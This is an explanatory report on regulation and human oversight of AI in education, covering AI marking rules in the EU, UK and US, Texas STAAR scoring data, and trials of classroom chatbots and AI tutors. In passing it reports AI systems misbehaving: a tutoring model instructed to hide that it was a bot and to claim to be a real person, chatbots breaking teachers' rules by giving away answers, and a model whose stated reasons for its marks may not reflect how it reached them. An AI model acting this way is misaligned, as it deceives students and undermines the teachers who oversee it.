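Much of the AI in laboratories falls outside these rules. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody "specifically developed" them and brought them into use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* explains that lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The recital also excludes research, testing and development on a future product until somebody markets it or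 puts it into service.

The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption narrow. A system that a chemistry department builds only to plan its own experiments should qualify, but a commercial chatbot developed for many purposes does not become exempt just because a chemist uses it. According to the recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

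The chatbot is still subject to the Act, but that does not make it high-risk. The education uses listed in Annex III do not include searching the literature or planning an experiment, so a researcher who uses a chatbot for either would not normally trigger Articles 14 and 26. Her university still has the literacy duty. If the laboratory's AI is part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, other parts of the Act or separate safety laws may apply.

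Education researchers have more reason to be careful. A team that builds an experimental AI marker and compares its marks with examiners' marks after students have received their results appears to be doing research. But if the university then uses the AI's marks to decide who passes, the system has a second purpose, and the team can no longer safely rely on the exemption.

The boundary is unclear, and stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice, according to Interoperable Europe. Other obligations still apply to exempt research. Under the recital, all research is expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Research-integrity guidelines set further requirements for scientists who use AI.

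### Decisions made solely by a machine

EU data-protection law already restricts some of the decisions that the AI Act will cover from 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions about university places or degree results would normally meet this test, but a comment on a practice paragraph would not. The European Commission notes that high-risk AI systems in education may lead to decisions covered by Article 22.

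Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

An institution cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm". European data-protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, in guidelines from 2018 that remain the standard reference. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Similarly, Baum and Laux do not count routine approval as oversight.

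This could be hard to demonstrate. A lecturer who approves 300 AI marks in a four-hour afternoon has an average of 48 seconds for each script, which is not enough time to read a 1,500-word essay.

A decision can also be automated for some people and not for others. In the admissions example above, staff read the 200 applications that the AI ranked highest and reject the other 1,800 unread, so those 1,800 rejections are in effect automated. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score automatically can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. The university's safest course is to have somebody read every application the ranking would eliminate, though this removes most of the time saved.

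The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means more freely than the EU rule does. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Restrictions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For all significant decisions made this way, organisations must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

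The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long advised that, to meet the legal test, reviewers should play an active part, weigh the AI's recommendation alongside other factors, and be able to go against it. Both the EU and UK tests depend on whether a person really took part in the decision, which is a lower standard than showing that the person improved it.

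### England's rule on AI marking

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has a stricter rule for the qualifications it controls. In September 2023 it wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark these qualifications (Ofqual, 2024). It told them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual was also concerned that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how an AI awards marks could make results unfair.

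The rule binds about 240 awarding organisations, which issue roughly 11 million certificates a year. It does not cover a teacher's choice of software for a weekly quiz, and universities set their own rules for marking degrees. The rule still allows AI to assist human markers or check the quality of their marking. Organisations can also keep using older marking software if human experts set the marking rules and the software cannot adapt beyond them, because Ofqual does not count this as AI.

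Ofqual was less definite about remote invigilation. In December 2023, it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only invigilator was "unlikely" to comply, and promised to review this position as evidence develops.

The ban on sole marking does not specify how much the human marker has to do. An examiner who glances at an AI's mark and accepts it has taken some part in the marking, but she does not seem to have supplied the judgement that the regulations require. Ofqual has since analysed ways of combining human and AI marking, including the risk that examiners anchor on the AI's mark if they see it first.

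### Academic judgement and student appeals

Universities in England and Wales have a legal protection that AI marking could weaken. A student who has exhausted a university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment". It can examine whether the university followed a fair process but cannot decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

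Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) that this protection applies only if an expert actually formed a view. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. A student cannot dispute the expert's opinion but can dispute whether there was one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact.

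The OIA has already handled a related complaint, in which an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation and the university denied it. In a case summary from July 2025, the OIA thought it reasonable to rely more on the marker's description of the process than on an AI detector. Dickinson points out that this defence becomes harder once AI is officially part of marking, because the marker can no longer say that no AI was involved and has to explain what she contributed.

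He is making a prediction about future complaints, which the case he describes did not settle. A lecturer who reads the whole essay, reaches her own mark and then compares it with the AI's has clearly exercised academic judgement. It is harder to say whether she has done so if she starts from the AI's mark and changes it only when something looks wrong. As she does less of the thinking herself, the university saves more time but has a weaker defence.

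A university that wants to keep the protection should be able to show what the marker thought. The simplest way is parallel marking, where the marker records a mark and a short reason before seeing the AI's mark. If the university shows her the AI's mark first, it should at least keep that mark, her final mark, her reasons for it, and a record of when she opened the script. Weaker protection would have some benefit for students, since it would let the OIA look into marking that no expert had really done.

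### The United States and UNESCO

American rules are more scattered, and the federal government has relied mainly on guidance. The US Department of Education recommended keeping a human in the loop in 2023, and in July 2025 it issued a letter on using federal grants for AI. The letter supports uses such as AI tutoring, on the principle that educators should lead them and AI should not replace teachers. It advises grant recipients on spending within existing law and does not create a general duty to check marks given by AI.

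Some states have gone further on the narrower question of who may teach. California passed a law in 2024 requiring the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. Illinois followed in 2025 with a law that stops community colleges from using AI in place of a faculty member as the only source of instruction. Both laws are binding, but they do more to protect teachers' jobs than to ensure that people grade students' work. A qualified instructor could comply with the California law and still let software do most of her grading.

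UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, advises governments. Its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) calls for a human-centred approach and suggests a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted in 2021, says AI should never displace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. A student could not enforce either document against a university, but a ministry can turn their principles into law and a university can write them into its own regulations.

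## Marking student work with AI

Where the rules let AI help with marking, a school or exam board has to decide who marks first, who sees whose mark, and which scripts a person reads. These choices largely determine whether the person finds the AI's mistakes.

Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, compares the main designs. It keeps the ban on AI as sole marker but discusses that case because it may matter for future policy. The gains and risks below mostly follow her analysis, and the last column suggests what staff could watch for.

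| Design | Gain | Risk | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, teacher approves | Feedback takes less time to write | The teacher stays close to the AI's mark, or approves it unread | Approvals take less time than reading the script would |
| Parallel marking: teacher and AI mark separately, then compare | The AI's mark cannot sway the teacher's first judgement | Little or no marking time saved; somebody has to settle disagreements | Teachers nearly always switch to the AI's mark once they see it |
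| Person marks, AI checks | A second opinion on scripts that normally get one marker | Markers learn to give the marks the AI expects | Second markers rarely change a mark that the AI has queried |
| AI marks, people re-mark a sample | Large savings | Wrong marks outside the sample stand | Agreement in the sample falls, overall or for one group of students |
| AI marks most scripts and routes unusual ones to people | People spend their time on the hard scripts | The AI gives a wrong mark with high confidence | Random checks find as many errors in unflagged scripts as in flagged ones |

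All of these designs are alternatives to marking that is already imperfect. In England's high-stakes exams, a second marker is unlikely to check an examiner's mark unless quality control selects the script or someone queries the result.

### When the teacher approves a suggested mark

The simplest design to add to existing software has the AI draft a mark and the teacher approve it. Williamson thinks this does not make exam marking more efficient if a person properly reviews every response. She also warns that reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or accept it uncritically, and thinks a second marker should look at any script on which the reviewer and the AI disagree.

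Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark when the right one is easy to work out. They showed each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece an exercise in their own subject, with a list labelling the pupil's five answers correct or incorrect and a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the generous version, where only one was.

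A computer randomly assigned each teacher one version and one of two labels, which attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far that mark was above or below the fair mark.

| Version | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
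|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the colleague label. That figure is the difference of 0.30, adjusted for each teacher's subject, county, experience and similar characteristics, divided by the colleague gap of 1.38. The unadjusted difference is 0.20, or about 14%. For generous marks, the study found no statistically detectable difference between the labels, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they did find that the AI label widened the gap more for harsh marks than for generous ones.

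The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Those who believed a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, though they could have found it by counting the correct answers. Anchoring probably explains some of this, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the study cannot show how far from the fair mark they would have been without one. Silicon Canals, a news site that examined the paper closely, suggests that many teachers prefer to mark upwards, which would bring them closer to 8 in the harsh version and take them further from 2 in the generous one.

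The AI label had a statistically clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology, but not among those who were older, less qualified, taught science or were less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so these results do not establish that the effect differs between the groups.

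Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their main result. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, and someone who has just left a mark unchanged has a reason to rate the grader highly. The paper is also inconsistent, because its explanation of the harsh result depends on the AI label raising perceived ability, yet it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions.

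A press release from Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, makes the finding sound broader than it is. The teachers generally rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, and they corrected its generous marks about as well as the colleague's.

A survey like this also cannot show how many errors teachers would catch in real marking. Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes, according to Silicon Canals, and no pupil received the result. The teachers had the correct answers in front of them, but not the AI's reasons or a record of its past accuracy. In practice, teachers might check less well when they are tired or the answers are ambiguous, and better when they know the pupil and have to defend the mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered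 a trial that fills one of these gaps by comparing teachers who see no AI mark with teachers who see one, with or without an explanation.

Even an AI's explanation of its marks may not help much in finding errors. Williamson cites research on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which found that the model's reasons for its marks might not reflect how it had reached them.

The teacher needs to see the original script, particularly if it is handwritten. Some software that reads handwriting now uses language models, which can replace an unusual word with a more likely one or "correct" a pupil's mistake. The AI may then award marks for something the pupil did not write, and a teacher who reads only the typed version cannot see the error.

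### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

Suppose a teacher using parallel marking gives an essay 12 out of 20 and the AI gives it 16. If the school reviews gaps of 3 or more marks, a second teacher reads the essay. The software should lock, or at least record, the first teacher's mark before it reveals the AI's. Otherwise, a busy teacher can look at the AI's mark first.

Williamson lists two advantages of this design, avoiding anchoring and the chance to monitor human markers. Whoever settles the disagreements must be confident weighing the merits and likely mistakes of both marks. The school should also check whether disagreements affect some groups of students more than others, for example because the AI responds to features of their language unrelated to the quality of their work. Williamson describes a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang, who asked GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, to score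 essays and to predict the race or ethnicity of their writers. The model was better at predicting race or ethnicity than at scoring, and the gap between its scores and human scores varied between the predicted groups.

Agreement between human and AI marks is weaker evidence of good AI marking than it seems, because the marks can correlate closely even when the AI and the human markers reward different features of an essay. For instance, if students who argue well also tend to write at length, an AI that rewards length could agree closely with humans who reward argument. It could then give too high a mark to a long, badly argued essay.

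The main drawback of parallel marking is cost, since a person still has to mark every script. It saves time mainly where a university would otherwise have paid for a second human marker.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* reports early findings from a year-long British pilot that the education technology agency began in 2025. Colleges and universities used AI for marking and feedback, on the condition that a person kept oversight. They tried three specialist tools (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic) and general ones such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

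Two problems came up in the pilot. One was unintentional steering, in which the AI's feedback influenced educators who were supposed to review it critically. They found it hard to keep their own view of a piece of work when the AI presented what looked like a complete evaluation. The other was minimal checking, in which an educator might only skim the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc attributes this to the pilot's aim of reducing workload, not to laziness. Participants reasonably expected to trust the AI to some extent, and wondered what the point of it was if they had to review everything carefully.

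Jisc found that what it calls "dual marking" could reconcile the two aims:

1. The educator reads the student's work and makes notes on its overall effectiveness and a few features that stand out.
2. She then opens the AI's draft feedback and compares it with her notes.
3. She gives the AI her comments on both the work and the draft.
4. The AI uses them to write a second draft, with detailed feedback on each marking criterion.

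Making notes first gives the educator something to compare with the AI's draft, but notes are less definite than a mark. "Clear argument, thin evidence" could describe an essay worth 12 or one worth 16, so she should also write down a provisional mark. Once the AI has her notes, its second draft will reflect them, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Jisc's findings, which come from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations, show that educators found the procedure useful, but not how many errors it caught or how much time it saved.

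Graide, by contrast, does not use a large language model. It compares each new answer with work the educator has already commented on and recommends the comments she gave to similar answers. Her job is to check that they fit, which Jisc compares to a master checking an apprentice's work. The suggestions are easier for her to judge because they are her own comments, but reusing them could also spread her mistakes. If she misunderstood an unusual but valid method in one script, Graide may recommend the same wrong comment for later scripts that use it.

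A university that adopts any of these procedures should put the order of the steps in its marking rules. A lecturer could satisfy the rule "A human must review AI marks" either by carefully marking the work in parallel with the AI or by quickly clicking to approve the AI's mark. Williamson considers it essential to specify who is accountable for the final mark, what status the human and AI marks have, and exactly what the human in the loop does. A rule could, for example, require the lecturer to record a mark and a reason before opening the AI's feedback, and a named colleague to decide any dispute.

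### When the person marks and the AI checks

An exam board can use AI to check human marking by having it mark the same scripts in the background. If the two marks differ widely, the script goes to a second human marker, and the original human mark stands unless another person changes it. The board can also use repeated discrepancies to identify an examiner who needs more training in the mark scheme. Ofqual particularly supports research into using AI for quality assurance in this way.

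Using AI to check marks requires less evidence than using it to set them. If the AI wrongly flags a correct mark, this usually takes up a few minutes of a second marker's time, whereas the same error by an AI that sets marks would put a wrong mark on the student's record. But the AI does not flag a wrong mark that matches its own assessment, so the board still needs to check some marks at random.

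The second marker should not see either of the earlier marks, for the same reason that the first should not see the AI's. Managers also need to be careful about how they use the discrepancies. If examiners lose work for often disagreeing with the AI, they have an incentive to guess its mark. Their marks would then look more consistent, but the AI would no longer provide a useful check.

The AI and the teacher can also mark different criteria. For example, the AI could mark spelling and grammar while the teacher marks the argument. Vaccaro and colleagues thought this kind of divided task was worth testing. Williamson is concerned that the two marks may not combine properly. If the AI rewards a well-organised paragraph under "language" and the teacher rewards it again under "structure", the student gets credit twice.

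### Re-marking a sample in Texas

Texas has combined sampling and routing on a very large scale since December 2023. Its State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include short written answers and essays. An automated engine scores all the answers written in English, and people rescore at least a quarter of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). When a person has scored an answer, the human score is the one used.

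The engine's developers train it separately for each question, on answers that people have already scored, to predict the score a person would give. It is not a chatbot. Texas adopted it when the state redesigned its tests to include much more writing. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million.

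The most detailed figures are in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that spring's reading and language tests. The engine scored 9.69 million answers, and people also scored about 28% of them. These were a random sample (about 10% of all answers), answers with unusual features (2%) and answers the engine scored with low confidence (16%). The human scorers did not see the engine's scores, so this was in effect parallel marking.

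The random sample shows how well the engine does on ordinary scripts. On the simplest questions, worth one point, its scores matched the human ones at least 93% of the time. Essays had separate scores for ideas (0 to 6) and language conventions (0 to 4), and these matched exactly only 49% to 61% of the time, depending on the question and which score was compared. Between 7% and 13% of the essay scores were more than a point apart.

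The engine was not necessarily wrong in all those cases, because human scorers often disagree too. When two of them rated the ideas in the same essay from 0 to 3, they gave the same rating 60% to 69% of the time. The engine met all the agency's main criteria for the random sample, but these criteria concern average scores and overall agreement. An engine can meet them and still give many students a different score than a person would have.

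Williamson asks what an exam board should do if a sample reveals a bad mark. The board may have to re-mark everything if nobody can explain the mark. With an explanation, it may only need to re-mark the affected scripts, but people will then have judged those students by slightly different criteria from the rest. In Texas, the agency told the Austin Chronicle that if the engine does not replicate human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers.

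Most schools could not do the same. Texas has a separate engine for each question and thousands of human-scored answers for retraining it. A school that uses a commercial chatbot cannot retrain the model, and Williamson notes that the owner may update it without warning. A school that checks a sample in the autumn may therefore learn little about the marks the same product gives in spring.

Sampling also depends on keeping enough skilled people. Many English examiners are practising teachers who use what they learn from marking in their teaching. Williamson warns that if exam boards stopped employing most of them, the education system could lose expertise, including the expertise needed to check the AI. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, raised a related worry about monitoring, telling the Austin Chronicle that "people stop checking."

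### Sending unusual scripts to people

Routing depends on the system identifying the scripts it is likely to mark wrongly. The Texas engine's confidence score is a statistical prediction of whether its mark will match a human marker's, based on earlier scripts marked by both. In spring 2024, the agency found that the engine agreed less well with human markers on low-confidence answers. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" would not be an adequate replacement, because current AI systems' confidence does not necessarily match their accuracy.

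Under the Texas rules, some answers automatically score zero and never go to a person, even for the random check. These include blank essays, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays mostly copied from the exam paper. In spring 2024, about 10% of the 3.2 million essays, or more than 300,000, fell into these categories. A computer can count words reliably, and most of these zeros are probably right. But a pupil who quotes too much from the passage could also get a zero, and the routine checks would not catch it.

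Texas schools have increasingly asked for STAAR tests to be rescored. Menchaca (2026) reported the rise for the Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) relays the newspaper's figures of 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human rescoring in 2026 raised more than 13,300 reading scores, or about 21% of those submitted.

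These numbers do not measure the engine's error rate, because schools choose which scripts to submit and pick those they think deserve more. A changed score also shows only that two markers disagreed, not which of them was right. The agency never lowers a score on review, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so even if the first and second scorers were equally good, ordinary disagreement between them would raise some scores and lower none. A Texas court made a similar point in July 2025, when it ruled against school districts that had challenged the system.

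People score only about a quarter of all answers, but they had originally scored 42% of those whose scores went up on appeal in 2026. This suggests that some appeals would still succeed if people replaced the engine. It does not show that people score worse than the engine, because the engine sends them many of the borderline answers.

Some results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. In 2025, Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests (from pupils aged about eight or nine) for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Schools can choose to submit the tests most likely to gain points, but so many large changes in one grade should prompt an investigation into how the tests were first scored.

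The consequences can be serious for individual pupils. One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests for review, and 22 came back with higher scores, which moved seven pupils from a fail to a pass. A review costs $50 unless the score changes. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money, and he was grateful that the district did so for them.

Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored essays in its reading and language tests automatically, without anyone having to ask, when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to a notice from the Texas Education Agency (2026). The law creating the programme that will replace STAAR in 2027–28 makes automatic rescoring of such borderline cases compulsory, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Universities could do the same with essays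 just below a pass or a degree boundary. Because this method selects essays by how much an error would affect the student, it works even if the AI's confidence is misleading.

### Does proper review remove the saving?

Participants in the Jisc pilot wondered why anyone would use AI if they had to check it carefully. A department can test that objection with some arithmetic. All the inputs here are assumptions, which the department should replace with its own figures.

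Suppose a department has 200 essays and the AI gives 20 of them a wrong mark. Marking an essay from scratch takes 15 minutes and, to keep things simple, always produces the right mark. Skimming the essay and the AI's feedback takes 3 minutes and catches 40% of the errors. Notes-first review takes 11 minutes and catches 85%. For routing, suppose the AI flags a quarter of the essays for full marking and these contain 60% of its errors.

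| Method | Calculation | Hours | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human marking | 200 × 15 min | 50 | 0 |
| Notes-first review | 200 × 11 min | 37 | 3 |
| Full marking of flagged essays | 50 × 15 min | 12.5 | 8 |
| Skim of every essay | 200 × 3 min | 10 | 12 |
| Full marking of a random sample | 20 × 15 min | 5 | About 18 |

Notes-first review saves about 13 hours compared with full marking, so the objection is wrong on these figures. The skim appears to save 40 hours, so using notes-first review instead loses two-thirds of that saving. In return, nine more students get the right mark, which takes about three extra hours of staff time per student.

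The random sample is meant to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and it does little to correct individual marks. Twenty essays are too few even for that estimate. The sample has about an 11% chance of containing none of the 20 errors, in which case the department might conclude that the AI was marking perfectly.

Whether careful review saves time depends mainly on how much writing the AI takes over. The teacher still has to read and judge the essay, so most of the four minutes has to be saved on writing feedback. When an exam marker records only a number, the AI has almost no writing to take over, which may be why Williamson sees no efficiency gain in full review while Jisc does. A department that normally gives two lines of comments should expect to save less time than one that gives a page.

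The result depends on the assumed catch rates, which neither Jisc nor the Greek experiment measured. If tired lecturers caught only 60% of the errors with notes-first review, they would leave eight wrong marks, as many as the routing method, which takes a third of the time. The calculation also leaves out correct marks that reviewers wrongly change. A department can measure its own catch rate by planting known mistakes among the AI's marks.

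The choice also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it got only four of the 200 essays wrong, notes-first review would take 27 hours longer than a skim and correct about two more marks, roughly 15 hours for each. A department might reasonably spend that time on borderline essays or on talking to students about their work instead.

Setting up the tool also takes up some of the 13 hours saved. Jisc found that vague marking criteria lead to confused and unhelpful feedback, so someone has to write and test a detailed mark scheme before marking starts. That is probably worthwhile for 200 essays, but notes-first review saves only two hours for a class of 30, and preparing the mark scheme could easily take longer.

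## Supervising AI tutors and classroom chatbots

A teacher can check a mark before releasing it, but a teacher with thirty pupils cannot read every chatbot answer first, because pupils expect help within seconds. The teacher can decide before the lesson how the chatbot should behave, a tutor can approve each message as the AI drafts it, or staff can read the conversations later.

### Setting up the chatbot

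In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 27 middle-school teachers who built chatbots at workshops in two US states in the summer of 2026. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour on a platform that required no programming. Each teacher described their chatbot's purpose, such as helping pupils plan a life-science experiment, and wrote rules for it, such as not giving direct answers. Most also gave it a persona (a character and a tone of voice). The platform sent these instructions to a language model with each question, and the teachers tested their chatbots by typing questions as a pupil might.

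Riahi and colleagues then compared the replies with what the teachers had asked for. They had a language model score the replies from 1 to 4 on four criteria, and counted a score of 3 or 4 as a pass.

| Criterion | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 24 | 88.9% |
| Keeps to the persona | 22 | 81.5% |
| Follows the rules | 19 | 70.4% |
| Serves the purpose | 16 | 59.3% |

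The chatbots did best at giving relevant answers in the right tone, which is what a teacher notices first. A teacher who tries a few questions and likes the answers could easily miss that the chatbot isn't following one of her rules.

The low figure for purpose is probably due in part to the scoring. To pass, a reply had to serve most parts of the stated purpose, and a reply to one question can hardly do that if the purpose is to plan a whole project. With so few chatbots, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 75%. The scoring model's marks exactly matched the human ones 83% of the time, but the researchers had revised its instructions using the same 58 exchanges, so it might match them less often on new exchanges.

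Chatbots sometimes break the rules that teachers set. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes an instructor who changed the prompt several times, but the chatbot kept answering the discussion questions. Another teacher told her chatbot not to give the answer and found that "one model gave the answer and the other didn't." If models differ this much, a teacher's rule could stop working when the supplier replaces the model, even if she hasn't changed any settings.

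A few test conversations will not reliably expose this. Suppose a chatbot gives away the answer in one in ten conversations. A teacher who tries five conversations has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing nothing wrong. With twenty, the chance falls to 12%. The tests should also include what pupils will try, such as pasting in the whole worksheet or insisting that the teacher said it was fine. A department could share one set of twenty tests and repeat it whenever the model changes.

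The teachers' tests were short and took place at a workshop, so real pupils would probably find more failures. Some teachers also struggled with the settings. One said she did not understand what the sliders for traits such as "assertiveness" did, and others asked for examples and on-screen tips.

### Approving each message

Having a human tutor approve every message gives much tighter control. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

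When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a prewritten hint. The other 74 got a text chat with a tutor, and the platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM drafted them. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each draft, but had to keep revising until they would have been happy to send the message as their own.

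The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited the other 926, though some of these edits only removed an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3%), because LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. One tutor imagined the student replying, "Can I go now?" About a third of the edits made a message clearer or corrected its facts or context, and a fifth adjusted its tone.

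The team reports no harmful drafts and five factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. One draft asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. But the tutors looked for errors only in the drafts they had edited. The review did not cover the other 2,691, so the count excludes any wrong message that a tutor approved without noticing.

The five errors are therefore the ones the tutors caught, and nobody knows how many they missed. If they missed five, they caught half. The team could have estimated the number missed by checking a random sample of approved drafts. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the error rate among approved drafts would be below about 1% (at 95% confidence), but the tutors could still have missed up to 27 errors.

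The learning results were good.

| Help the student received | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Tutor approving LearnLM's drafts | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over tutors alone on the next unit is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The trial can estimate the effect of adding AI drafts to a tutor's work. It can't estimate the effect of the tutor's checking, because it had no group in which LearnLM wrote to students without a tutor.

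Conditions also favoured the AI. The platform gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and the probable misconception behind it. A chatbot discussing a history essay would have to infer all of this. Google and Eedi were evaluating their own product.

This arrangement is attractive in practice mainly because one tutor might help more students at once. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. But they switched between the two kinds of chat within the same lessons, so the team could not measure how many more students each tutor could handle.

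Students knew when they joined the trial that tutors might use AI, but they could not tell which kind of chat they were in. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and its instructions included a reply reminding rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". These instructions are defensible only if the tutor reads every message.

### Reading the conversations afterwards

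Live approval requires a tutor to be online whenever students are working. Reviewing records later is easier to schedule, but someone still has to be motivated to read them. Faas and colleagues spent three months studying how people experience this work.

Eight tutors on a statistics course at Saarland University in Germany oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. The tutors were advanced students who also taught tutorials and graded exercises. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations, identify anything the assistant had done badly, and write feedback on how it should have behaved. This required at least 480 reviews over twelve weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the minimum number of reviews would cover about a fifth of them, assuming each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors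 reviewed the same one.

Faas and colleagues assessed the work against five features of good oversight work, which they had taken from research on job design:

- **Stimulating:** it uses a variety of skills and feels worthwhile.
- **Mastery:** overseers understand the AI and their own role, and get feedback on how well they are doing.
- **Autonomous:** they have some control over how and when they work.
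- **Relational:** the work connects them with colleagues and with the people the AI affects.
- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable, and the division of tasks between person and AI is clear.

These features affect the quality of oversight as well as the tutors' comfort. An overseer who is bored or sees no point in the task will find it hard to keep paying attention, and sustained attention is part of what Sterz and colleagues mean by self-control.

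One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The tutors also completed four questionnaires and discussed the work at two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. They had few complaints about autonomy and found the workload manageable, but they had problems with the other three features. Tutors found the reading repetitive, calling it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one eventually did not want to read any more. Another said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

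In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Nearly all the tutors valued it, because they could pick the more interesting ones |
| Peer sharing | Let them show a conversation to the other tutors, with a comment | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments sooner and more often |
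| Save for later | Let them set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them write to the student concerned | It made corrections more direct, but students could not reply |
| Change to the AI | Rewrote the assistant's instructions using the tutors' feedback | It made the work feel more worthwhile, but it happened only once |

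Even after these changes, the tutors' main doubt was whether their feedback made any difference. The doubt was reasonable. For the first two months the feedback changed nothing that students saw, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The instructions in the week-9 rewrite were mainly to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. At the final workshop, one tutor was still asking whether the reviews would be "valued and considered". A course that wants careful reviews should probably update the assistant more often and tell tutors which of their comments led to each change.

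The tutors were also unsure what to look for. One noticed that they had seen a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The American teachers made a rough version of this decision when they wrote a purpose and rules for their chatbots. A course team could write something similar and give it to both the assistant and the tutors who review its conversations.

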